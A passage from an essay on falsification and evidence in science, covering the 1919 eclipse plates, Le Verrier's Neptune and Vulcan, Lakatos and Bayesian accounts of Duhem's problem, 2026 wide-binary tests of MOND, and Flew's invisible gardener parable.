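In *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980), the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had no clear ground for giving the Principe plates more weight than the astrograph's. The astrograph's images were better than those from Principe and showed more stars. Earman and Glymour calculated a standard deviation of 0.48 for the astrograph and 0.44 for Principe, and concluded that the two sets deserved about equal weight. William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had made the same point in 1923, remarking that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear".

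Earman and Glymour also thought that the 4-inch plates were weaker support for Einstein than they looked. The result from those plates was 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's value, while the Principe result was 1.7 standard deviations from Newton's. They inferred that the 4-inch result was not enormously better evidence for Einstein than the Principe result was for Newton.

Their explanation was that Eddington wanted Einstein to be right. He already believed the theory, and he was a Quaker and pacifist who hoped British support for a German scientist's theory would help reconcile the two countries' scientists after the war. His later books gave the results from Principe and the 4-inch telescope but never mentioned the astrograph.

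The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch brought the story to a much larger audience in *The Golem* (1993). They wrote that Eddington and Dyson "did their own throwing out and ignoring of discrepancies". Daniel Kennefick points out in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) that Collins and Pinch did not accuse anyone of fudging data, and mainly wanted to show that no single experiment decides between theories. This caution disappeared as the story spread. Kennefick found that an online review of a later popular book called Eddington "a dab hand at faking results".

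### Who set the plates aside

Eddington almost certainly did not make the decision to reject the astrograph's result. Kennefick went through the measurement sheets from Greenwich, where Davidson and a colleague had measured the Sobral plates under Dyson's direction. The note rejecting the result appears to be in Dyson's handwriting. Eddington was in Cambridge and heard the news by letter. On 3 October 1919 he replied that he was glad the 4-inch plates gave the full deflection "not only because of theory", but also because he could not reconcile his own plates with the half deflection.

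Dyson had no comparable wish to see Einstein proved right. He doubted the theory beforehand, and wrote to an American astronomer in 1920 that the result "was contrary to my expectations". He could still have made a mistake, but he is unlikely to have been biased in Einstein's favour.

Another letter is harder to classify. In a draft of the report, Dyson averaged the results of the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83, close to Einstein's figure. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by combining a result that agreed with one that didn't. If he had been determined to help Einstein by any means, he would have left the average in. But he also complained that it made the mean "come so near the truth", so he clearly believed Einstein's figure was correct.

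While developing the astrograph's plates in Brazil, Davidson remarked that "it seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates" (Crispino and Kennefick, 2019, *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*). Popper would have wanted the astronomers to agree beforehand on a rule for rejecting plates, and they had not done so, but Davidson at least distrusted these ones before anybody knew which theory they would favour.

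Eddington's preference may have mattered more on Principe, where he alone derived a result from two cloudy plates. Kennefick allows that another astronomer might have thrown them away.

### What the plates were worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much each set of plates should count. Suppose that errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. If a telescope gives the result m with standard deviation s, the ratio of Einstein to Newton is:

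exp{[(m − 0.87)² − (m − 1.75)²] / 2s²}

The ratio for Principe is exp{[0.74² − 0.14²] / 0.405}, or about 3.7. The table gives the other ratios, using Earman and Glymour's own figure of 0.48 for the astrograph's error.

| Plates | Result (arcseconds) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 3.7 to 1 for Einstein |
| Sobral astrograph, if the scale changed | 0.93 ± 0.48 | about 4 to 1 for Newton |
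| Sobral astrograph, if it did not | 1.52 ± 0.48 | about 2 to 1 for Einstein |
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | about 80 million to 1 for Einstein |

On the reading least favourable to Einstein, the astrograph and Principe results roughly cancel out, so the 4-inch plates decide between his theory and Newton's. The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's value and more than six from Newton's. Earman and Glymour missed this because they asked how far each result lay from only one theory.

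The critics also wrote that the best estimate from all three telescopes would have to fall between the two predictions. A plain average, about 1.5, does fall between them, but an average should give more weight to more precise results. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, calculated such an average using the critics' own error for the astrograph and got 1.82 ± 0.16, which is closer to Einstein's prediction than the 4-inch result alone.

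Their main complaint is that the figure of 0.48 measures the scatter in the astrograph's results, or how much the values from individual plates differ from one another, rather than the uncertainty of their mean. The uncertainty of a mean is usually smaller than the scatter because random errors partly cancel, but it must also allow for systematic error, which affects all the plates alike and does not cancel. The 0.44 for Principe was an uncertainty of this kind. The comparable figures for scatter were 0.22 for Principe and 0.47 for the astrograph.

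Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody are right about the mistake, but correcting it does not by itself help Einstein. If the astrograph's errors were purely random, the uncertainty of a mean over sixteen plates would be the scatter divided by four, or 0.12. The astrograph plates would then favour Newton by about 12 billion to 1, far more than the 4-inch plates favour Einstein. In 1980 the physicist Francis Everitt similarly gave the astrograph's result an error of only 0.05 and called it very reliable-looking.

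The two telescopes stood side by side and photographed the same stars through the same air, so the light reaching them had bent by the same amount. Their measurements could not both be right to within such small errors, so at least one must have had a large systematic error. The dispute is about which one.

There were good reasons to suspect the astrograph. It had visibly lost focus, and the deflections from its last four plates differed from those of the first twelve by about 100 per cent, as if something had changed during the eclipse. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody put its uncertainty at about 0.9 arcseconds, which makes it nearly worthless as a test. The 4-inch telescope gave similar star images at the eclipse and in July, and Dyson and colleagues got consistent values for its scale from measurements in two directions.

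The ratio of 80 million to 1 isn't reliable either. It assumes that errors follow a normal curve, on which errors of six standard deviations hardly ever occur. But that curve describes the sum of many small, independent errors, and an unnoticed change of scale would have shifted all seven plates together. The standard deviation of 0.18 arcseconds includes some allowance for this, since the random part is only about 0.13, but the allowance is an estimate. If the true uncertainty was twice as large, the ratio falls to about 95 to 1. If instead there was a 1% chance that a hidden fault had made every result between 0 and 3 arcseconds equally likely, the ratio is about 290 to 1, and with a 10% chance it is about 27 to 1. These ratios seem a fairer measure of how strong the plates' evidence was in 1919, and they still outweigh the astrograph's 4 to 1.

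### The plates measured again

Dyson's staff had assumed that something was wrong with the astrograph, and nobody checked this for sixty years, until astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral plates for the 1979 centenary of Einstein's birth. The Principe plates seem to be lost.

They used a modern measuring machine and, unlike their predecessors, measured the astrograph's plates in both directions, which made it much easier to separate the scale from the deflection. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11, and the astrograph's gave 1.55 ± 0.34, almost the same as the alternative figure of 1.52 that Dyson's team had published but not used.

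Taken alone, the new astrograph result favours Einstein by only about 6 to 1. The astronomers also knew what answer to expect, although the machine and the software made it harder for that expectation to affect the result. But the remeasurement removes most of the evidence for Newton, because 0.93 now seems to result from the method used in 1919.

Few people noticed the remeasurement. In *A Brief History of Time* (1988), the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that later examination of the photographs had shown errors as large as the effect being measured. Andrew Murray, who had led the remeasurement, published a letter with a colleague pointing out that it had found no errors that large.

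### What the deflection could not decide

Earman and Glymour's other objection, which depends only partly on their statistics, is that Eddington offered a false choice between three possibilities. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that these were the only predictions with a strong theoretical basis at the time, which is a fair defence of the experiment. But a likelihood ratio compares only the theories someone has included. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory of gravity that predicted the same deflection as Einstein's. The eclipse plates give a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two theories, and physicists needed other tests to eliminate Whitehead's.

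Einstein's theory had also apparently failed a test. It predicted that gravity would shift lines in the Sun's spectrum slightly towards the red, but Charles St. John of the Mount Wilson Observatory in California had looked for the shift in 1917 and not found it. When Dyson announced the eclipse results on 6 November 1919, the physicist Ludwik Silberstein objected that without the red shift "the whole theory collapses". Eddington answered that the plates confirmed Einstein's law of gravitation, whether or not the rest of the theory was right. The orbit of Mercury already supported the law.

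Peter Coles stresses in *A Revolution in Science* that the results were controversial at the time. Silberstein's objection shows that the theory was controversial, but the record of the meeting contains no challenge to the choice of plates.

A strict reader of Popper might say that physicists should have given up general relativity in 1917. They waited, and this turned out to be justified, because movements of gas in the Sun's atmosphere made the red shift very hard to measure. According to Earman and Glymour's work on the three tests, as Kennefick reports it, the success of the eclipse test led St. John and other sceptics to reverse their verdict on the red shift. So one ambiguous measurement changed how physicists interpreted another. Physicists first measured the red shift reliably in 1960, with gamma rays in a tower at Harvard.

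### Whether a rule could have settled it

The philosopher Michael Strevens (2020), in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine*, uses the eclipse to argue that no fixed rule can tell scientists when to accept a refutation. Popper advised scientists who blame an instrument for a failed prediction to test that explanation or repeat the experiment. Physicists did so in 2011, when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and found a loose cable. But the eclipse astronomers, back in England, could not find out how the Sun had affected a mirror in Brazil months before, and an equally good field of stars would not surround an eclipsed Sun again for many years. Strevens concludes that they had to rely on personal judgement.

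He attributes that judgement to Eddington, but the Greenwich papers contradict this. He also says that the 4-inch telescope must have had a systematic fault because its result was too high, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. His main point still holds despite both errors. In November 1919 there was no rule Dyson could have used to decide how much weight to give the astrograph, and Popper never claimed to have one.

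But the judgement was easier to check than this suggests. If the astrograph had given a misleading result, as the astronomers suspected, a better measurement of the same plates would show a larger deflection, and in 1979 it did. Setting the plates aside was therefore not ad hoc in Popper's sense. Astronomers could also repeat the test at another eclipse soon afterwards.

### 1922 and after

Dyson wanted the test repeated before he considered the matter closed. Seven teams went to Australia for the eclipse of September 1922, and three got results. The most precise came from Campbell and Robert Trumpler of the Lick Observatory, who found 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds. The other two teams' values ranged from 1.2 to 2.3.

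Campbell at first reported evidence against Einstein. The Lick Observatory had photographed an eclipse in 1918 with borrowed lenses, and in July 1919 he told British astronomers that the plates ruled out the larger deflection, which Einstein had predicted. His colleague Heber Curtis, who had taken the photographs, went on measuring them for another year. After Curtis left the observatory in 1920, Campbell and his staff measured them again. The images were doubled and smeared, and Curtis's values ranged from 0.22 to 1.76. Curtis, who predicted that Einstein's theory would "go into the discard" within ten years, wanted to publish the results as indecisive, but Campbell did not publish them. According to Earman and Glymour, the work taught Campbell's staff much of what they needed for the 1922 eclipse. The 1922 result did not persuade Curtis. Calling himself a heretic, he wrote that there might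 be a deflection but that he was not ready to accept the theory.

Dyson, by contrast, now accepted that no hidden systematic error had spoiled the 1919 result. Later eclipses added little precision. Will reports that they gave values between three-quarters and one and one-third times Einstein's prediction. He adds that a 1973 expedition to Mauritania had computers and a temperature-controlled telescope shed, but ran into a dust storm and did hardly better than earlier expeditions.

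Radio telescopes can observe distant sources close to the Sun in daylight, so physicists no longer need eclipses to measure the deflection. They now write the deflection at the Sun's edge as ½(1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds, where γ measures how much mass curves space. The Newtonian value corresponds to γ = 0 and Einstein's to γ = 1. The 4-inch plates gave a γ of about 1.26 ± 0.21. By 2011, radio measurements of the deflection had confirmed Einstein's value to about one part in 10,000. The delay of radio signals passing near the Sun also depends on γ, and in 2003 physicists used signals exchanged with the Cassini spacecraft to obtain a γ of 1.000021 ± 0.000023.

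## Neptune and Vulcan: one failed prediction, two places to put the blame

General relativity had its first success in November 1915, four years before the eclipse, when Einstein showed that it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had found the drift in 1859 and attributed it to an unseen planet. This was reasonable, because in 1846 he had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus the same way, and other astronomers had then found Neptune. Both times a prediction from Newton's law failed, and Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He was right about Uranus, but the drift in Mercury's orbit was due to a fault in Newton's law.

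### The planet that was there

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of its future positions, calculated from Newton's law and the pull of the known planets. He could not fit a single orbit to both the observations since 1781 and older ones by astronomers who had mistaken Uranus for a star, so he discarded the older ones. Uranus still soon strayed from his tables, and by the mid-1840s it was about two arcminutes from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's width in the sky.

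George Airy, then Astronomer Royal, suspected that gravity might not quite follow Newton's law as far from the Sun as Uranus. Le Verrier assumed that it did, and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin observatory, where Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest began searching on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted position.

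According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper used this case to illustrate a legitimate change to an auxiliary assumption, because the new planet and Newton's equations together implied a position that astronomers could check. The prediction succeeded partly by luck. Le Verrier put the planet about a fifth too far from the Sun and gave it about twice its real mass, but these errors largely cancelled out over the years that mattered. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident, which seems too harsh, since Galle needed only the planet's direction, and Le Verrier got that right.

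### The planet that was not

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun moves slowly around it. The pull of the other planets explains about 531 arcseconds of this movement per century. Le Verrier found about 38 more that it did not explain, a figure the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. At that rate, the ellipse would take three million years to turn once around the Sun.

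Le Verrier first considered whether Venus might be about a tenth heavier than believed. That would have explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would also have disturbed the Earth's orbit, and astronomers would have noticed. So he proposed a planet, or a ring of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to say that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and calculated an orbit of just under twenty days, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Even on Le Verrier's figures, it had only about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to cause the drift by itself. The astronomer Emmanuel Liais had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same time as Lescarbault and had seen nothing.

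Astronomers searched for Vulcan for about fifty years. Le Verrier predicted that it might cross the Sun in March 1877, but nobody saw it. During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported unknown objects near the Sun, but they had probably seen known stars. The Lick Observatory photographed the sky around the Sun at eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no new planet.

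Others explained Mercury's orbit differently. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which fit Mercury's orbit but turned out not to fit the Moon's. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger blamed thin clouds of dust around the Sun, and unseen matter was still a popular explanation shortly before Einstein solved the problem.

General relativity gives the extra movement per orbit as:

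6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the constant of gravitation, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit, and e is a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers already knew all these values. The result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein's 1913 version of the theory had given only 18 arcseconds, and he kept working with it for two more years.

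### Whether a rescue is always possible

Le Verrier's two rescues have the same logical form, so that form cannot show which of them was legitimate. Popper's rule against ad hoc changes does not separate them either, because Vulcan was as testable as Neptune. If Vulcan existed, it would sometimes cross the face of the Sun and should be visible during solar eclipses. Le Verrier was therefore following good Popperian practice when he proposed it in 1859.

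Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a failed prediction does not show which of its premises is false. He also denied that an experiment could prove one theory by refuting its rival, since both might be false. He thought physicists eventually settle such questions by "good sense", which he did not reduce to rules.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that people make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. Philosophers now often combine the two claims as the Duhem-Quine thesis, although Duhem's is much easier to defend.

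In 1960 Grünbaum replied to the stronger claim by arguing that logic does not guarantee that anyone can find a new auxiliary assumption which, together with the theory, predicts what was observed. Le Verrier's heavier Venus shows the difficulty, because it corrected the prediction for one orbit but made the prediction for another wrong. A trivial replacement is always available, such as "if Newton's law is true, Mercury drifts by an extra 43 arcseconds", but it explains nothing. Quine conceded in a 1962 letter that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

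Grünbaum's reply is correct but of limited help to a working scientist. It shows that a rescue may not exist, but an astronomer in 1880 needed to know whether one did. Seeliger proposed his dust cloud only in 1906, after several other rescues had failed.

### Lakatos's test and its missing deadline

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, proposed judging a series of theories over time rather than a single theory at a single moment. He called such a series a research programme. Each programme has a hard core that its supporters have decided not to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may change. A programme is progressive if the changes predict new facts and observers then find at least some of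 them. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have already found.

Both changes predicted a new planet, but astronomers found only Neptune, so Neptune passes this test and Vulcan fails. The test gives the right answer in both cases, but only after astronomers have looked for the planet.

General relativity explained Mercury's drift, but this was not a new prediction, since Le Verrier had reported the drift 56 years earlier. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar suggested in 1973 that a fact should count as new if the theorist did not design the theory to fit it. This amendment seems sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on Einstein's intentions, and he knew about Mercury's drift and hoped to explain it. The bending of starlight was a new prediction by either standard.

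The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend saw a larger problem in Lakatos's standard, which had no time limit and therefore no practical force. Lakatos did not require anyone to abandon a degenerating programme, because it might recover. "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend asked. The history suggests no obvious limit. Waiting was right for the astronomers who got Neptune 25 years after Bouvard's tables and for the physicists who waited more than forty years for a reliable measurement of the red shift, but those who waited for Vulcan never found it.

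Lakatos answered that people may stay with a failing programme as long as they admit its record, but that journals may refuse their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them. Feyerabend thought this conceded the argument, because Lakatos still could not call the people who stayed irrational. He was right about that, but a public record of successes and failures is useful even without a fixed point for abandoning a programme, since others can use it to decide what to work on.

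Lakatos also objected to Popper. He imagined astronomers before Einstein who find a planet off its predicted path. They propose an unseen planet, then a cloud of dust, and keep proposing new explanations as each one fails. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos thought they would never give up Newton's theory this way, because they had no other theory to turn to. Popper had asked psychoanalysts what observation would make them give up their theory, and Lakatos asked him what observation would make a Newtonian give up Newton's.

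Popper replied in 1974 that Newton's theory rules out countless conceivable motions, and that Lakatos's story covers only the modest deviations that a hidden body might cause. If the Earth began to speed up along its present path while the Moon and the planets carried on as before, no hidden planet could explain it, so Newton's theory is falsifiable. But this does not settle the case of Mercury, whose discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century is the kind of modest deviation that Lakatos had in mind. Popper's method did not oblige astronomers to drop Newton's theory over Mercury, especially while they had no rival theory that gave the right figure.

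### Dividing the blame with numbers

In *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (1979), Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to show how a failed prediction can make an auxiliary assumption much less probable while barely lowering the probability of the theory. His method is easy to apply to an anomaly in a planet's orbit.

Suppose that an astronomer gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.90 and the assumption "there is no further planet" a prior of 0.60, and treats the two as independent. The anomaly is impossible if both are true. It has a probability of 0.5 whenever there is a further planet, and 0.05 if Newton is wrong and there is none, because a wrong theory could go wrong in many other ways. Multiplying the priors by these figures gives:

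| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, no further planet | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, further planet | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Newton wrong, no further planet | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Newton wrong, further planet | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |

The products add up to 0.203, so the posterior probability of Newton's theory is 0.180/0.203, or about 0.89, and that of "no further planet" is 0.003/0.203, or about 0.015. The anomaly barely changes the probability of the theory but makes the assumption very improbable, although the assumption began as more likely true than false. An astronomer with these priors should therefore look for a planet, whether the anomaly is in the orbit of Uranus or of Mercury.

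Suppose that each search has a 10 per cent chance of missing a planet that is really there, independently of the others. Every failed search divides the second and fourth products by ten and leaves the third unchanged. The first two columns of figures below show the result. The last two add a rival like Einstein's, which takes a tenth of the prior for "Newton wrong, no further planet", or 0.006, and is assumed to make the anomaly 95 per cent probable.

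| Evidence | Newton | No further planet | Newton, with a rival | No further planet, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly only | 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| One failed search | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Two failed searches | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Three failed searches | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The failed searches shift the blame from the assumption to the theory, and this happens sooner when the theory has a rival. Without a rival, the 94 per cent left after three searches belongs mostly to theories that nobody has thought of, which astronomers cannot use to calculate an orbit. That may be why Lakatos's astronomers keep the old theory. Real searches were also less independent than assumed here. Dust too thin for one telescope to detect may be too thin for all of them, so someone who believed in Seeliger's clouds could reasonably give the failed searches much less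 weight.

By contrast, the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory, because Galle found the planet where Le Verrier had predicted. If the theory were no guide, the chance of finding a planet within a degree of the predicted place along the zodiac would be about 2 in 360. If the theory were right, the chance might be one half, allowing for Le Verrier's rough orbit. The posterior probability of Newton's theory then rises above 0.99. This is Lakatos's test in another form. But general relativity predicts practically the same position for Neptune, so the discovery could favour Newton's theory only over theories that predict a different position.

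Dorling's own example was the Moon, which has appeared to speed up slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace had explained this from Newton's theory in 1787, but in 1853 Adams showed that a correct calculation accounted for only about half of it. Dorling's auxiliary assumption was that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. He also began with probabilities of 0.90 for the theory and 0.60 for the assumption, and he judged the observed effect about fifty times more probable if tidal friction mattered than if friction didn't matter and Newton was wrong. The theory's probability stayed just under 0.90, while the assumption's fell to 0.003. Astronomers later blamed the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation and so make the Moon seem to move faster.

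Dorling chose his figures to resemble the opinions of astronomers at the time, and someone with other opinions would get a different answer. The figure of 0.05 matters a good deal in the planetary example. If it were 0.5, the probability of Newton's theory would fall to 0.78 as soon as the anomaly appeared. Astronomers, like the two mechanics with the old cables, can reasonably disagree about such figures at first, but the disagreement becomes much harder to defend after several good searches.

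### Dark matter or a different law

Astronomers now face Le Verrier's choice on a larger scale. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than Newton's law allows if galaxies contain only visible matter. Most physicists keep the accepted law and add dark matter, a substance they detect only by its gravity. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead. In his theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), gravity is stronger than Newton predicted where accelerations fall below about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

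MOND has predicted the rotation of disc galaxies very well, while dark matter better explains galaxy clusters and the universe as a whole. Physicists have searched for dark matter particles for decades without success. This is weaker evidence against dark matter than the eclipse photographs that showed no planet were against Vulcan, because many versions of the dark matter hypothesis imply particles that existing detectors would miss.

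Wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the distance between the Earth and the Sun (one astronomical unit), seemed to offer a cleaner test. Such a pair is too small to contain a significant amount of dark matter, so dark matter can't explain an anomaly there. For a star like the Sun, accelerations fall to MOND's threshold at about 7,000 astronomical units. Well beyond that distance, MOND predicts orbital speeds about 20 per cent higher than Newton's law does, once the pull of the rest of the Galaxy is included. Because speed varies with the square root of the strength of gravity, this means gravity about 1.4 times as strong.

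The data come mainly from Gaia, a European space telescope that measured the positions and motions of more than a billion stars. One orbit takes roughly a million years, so astronomers see only an instant of it and have to compare many pairs. They usually calculate:

ṽ = v / √(GM/r)

v is the relative speed of the two stars and r their separation, both as they appear on the sky, and M is their combined mass. The typical value of ṽ should be about the same for close and wide pairs if Newton's law holds, but should rise by about a fifth as the separation passes the threshold if MOND is right. But it may also rise if a pair includes a hidden third star or if the two stars are only passing each other.

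### One catalogue, two laws of gravity

Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, selected pairs from Gaia's third data release with strict rules meant to remove such cases, and found no rise. In their cleanest sample, of 1,216 pairs within 130 parsecs (about 420 light years), the data favoured Newton over MOND by about 1,500 to 1. When they extended a less strictly filtered sample to 150 parsecs, the data favoured MOND by 12 to 1. After they removed stars that Gaia sometimes records as more than one source, the data favoured Newton by 88 to 1. Removing these stars is reasonable, since they may have hidden companions, but it changed the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

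Cookson and colleagues also scored eleven earlier studies against a checklist of seventeen points and concluded that apparent signs of MOND fade as methods improve. Three of the studies, all from 2023, scored 8. The team accepted the one that favoured Newton, which two of its members had written, and rejected the two that favoured a departure from his law. Some faults matter more than others, and the team also rejected an earlier paper that Cookson had co-written. Still, the checklist would be more persuasive if both sides had agreed on it before the scoring began.

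Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, replied in July that only 61 of the pairs lay beyond the threshold, where the two theories differ most. In their simulations, so few pairs could not reliably distinguish Newton from MOND. They took 481 pairs beyond the threshold, all within 150 parsecs, from a catalogue that members of the opposing group had compiled and shared. These pairs favoured MOND and differed from Newton's prediction by more than three standard deviations. When they split a similar sample into four parts of the sky, each with fewer than 90 distant pairs, two favoured MOND, one favoured Newton and one was mixed.

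This is a strong objection to the 1,500 to 1 figure. Part of that figure also comes from pairs near the threshold, where a more recent simulation of MOND gives speeds much closer to the Newtonian prediction. So the two groups disagree about both which stars to count and what MOND predicts.

Chae and Yoon also criticised a rule that discards pairs with an uncertain ṽ. When applied to simulated Newtonian pairs, the rule removed many of the faster pairs at large separations, which could hide a real rise. They accept that this matters less for nearby stars, so it cannot explain much of the disagreement within 150 parsecs.

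Hidden third stars are harder to deal with because nobody can count them directly. Chae and Yoon estimated their number from close pairs, where both theories predict the same speeds. Explaining the distant pairs without changing the law of gravity would have required hidden stars in about 41 per cent of the nearby systems, but then the close pairs would not have fitted Newton's law. This is good evidence if hidden stars are about equally common in close and distant pairs, which Cookson and colleagues also assume.

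### The same 36 pairs

Other astronomers have tried to avoid these statistical problems by measuring how fast the stars move towards or away from Earth as well as across the sky. Chae and co-workers assembled 36 pairs with precise measurements of this kind and found gravity about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law implies. Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, analysed the same 36 pairs and got 1.00, with a range of 0.81 to 1.24. When they changed how their model treated the size of each orbit, they got 1.56.

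The size of the orbit matters because of the equation that gives a pair's speed:

v² = γ(GM/r)(2 − r/a)

In this equation, v and r are the speed and separation in three dimensions, γ is the strength of gravity relative to Newton's law, and a is half the length of the orbit. A fast pair may have a large γ, or it may be near its closest approach on a very long orbit. Saad and Ting let the size of each orbit vary freely, guided by what astronomers know about wide binaries. The other method calculates that size from the observed separation and the orbit's remaining features.

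In October, Chae, Park and Yoon (2026) replied in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* that the two methods should give the same result, because they describe the same orbits and astronomers know the separation on the sky to about 0.1 per cent. They let the size vary freely in their program and still found gravity about 1.7 times as strong. They blamed the Newtonian result on a serious error in Saad and Ting's code, or on measurement errors set far too large. Their mathematical point looks right, since rewriting an equation should not change the strength of gravity. The difference must therefore come from the prior assumptions, the assumed errors or the code. A third group could find out which by running both programs on the 36 pairs.

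That would not settle the question of gravity, though. In some of the pairs, the stars move relative to each other faster than the escape speed under Newton's law. Chae and colleagues treat these pairs as bound by gravity that is stronger than Newton's law predicts. A Newtonian can say that they are not bound, or that an unseen third star is disturbing them. So the test raises the same choice between a hidden body and a new law that it was supposed to avoid. Here, at least, astronomers can look for the hidden star, and the team that chose the 36 pairs had already tried to exclude such companions.

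Other results are mixed. Saad and Ting's earlier study, *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025), found a conflict with MOND of two or three standard deviations, depending on the assumed change in gravity near the threshold. *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (October 2026) reports no evidence of an anomaly.

Radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft near Saturn, combined with data on the rotation of galaxies, conflicts strongly with the standard versions of MOND. Cookson and colleagues suggest that MOND might still hold if it applied only at the scale of galaxies, or only where matter is thinly spread. This change would be ad hoc by Popper's rule unless it led to a new test.

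At the start of December 2026, measurements of wide binaries had not settled the choice between Newton and MOND. Gaia's fourth data release, published on 2 December, draws on 66 months of observations, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026). It should provide many more pairs and better measurements of each. More data will reduce the problem of small samples, but it will not by itself settle which pairs the two groups should discard. They could agree on that now, and on the speeds MOND predicts near the threshold, before either group has calculated a result from the new catalogue.

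## The invisible gardener: evidence for and against God

Le Verrier attributed the drift in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet and told other astronomers where to look, so they could search for it. In 1950 the British philosopher Antony Flew described a man who believes in an unseen gardener and, after each failed search, says the gardener is harder to detect than he had claimed before. Flew suspected that religious people often defend their belief in God this way, and he asked them what evidence would make them give it up.

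### The clearing in the jungle

Flew developed the story from *Gods*, an article by the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers come upon a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One thinks a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests that the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electrified barbed-wire fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs stay quiet. The believer now says that the gardener is intangible, has no scent and cannot feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

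In this way a bold claim can suffer what Flew, in *Theology & Falsification*, called "the death by a thousand qualifications". His main example was the claim that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of inoperable throat cancer, the child's human father is frantic to help, but God gives no obvious sign of concern. The believer explains that God's love is not merely human, or is inscrutable. Flew asked what such love would guarantee against, and what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence.

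Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so we can find out what people are asserting by asking what they would count against it. If they would let nothing count against it, he concluded, they are denying nothing and therefore asserting nothing.

The first step is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A statement can have a clear opposite that nobody could establish by observation. For example, the opposite of "a swan of another colour exists somewhere" is that no such swan exists anywhere, which no number of observations could establish. Popper treated the existence of God in much the same way. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he used "there is an all-powerful, all-knowing personal spirit" as an example of a statement that is irrefutable, and so outside science, but still meaningful.

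In a letter to the magazine Philosophy Now, Flew later wrote that he had never called theological assertions meaningless and had only challenged believers to make clear what they meant. That fairly describes his question. But in his reply to his first critics, he also wrote that when believers refuse to let anything conceivable count against their assertions, those assertions are "really vacuous". Popper would not have agreed that they are vacuous for that reason.

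The parable is also slightly unfair to the believer, because few religious people have thought that a fence or a dog could detect God. The explorer's qualifications are retreats only if he started with an ordinary gardener in mind. Some religious claims rule out something definite, such as a prophecy that names the day of a disaster, but Flew was asking about the general claim that a loving God exists.

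### A lunatic, a partisan and two travellers

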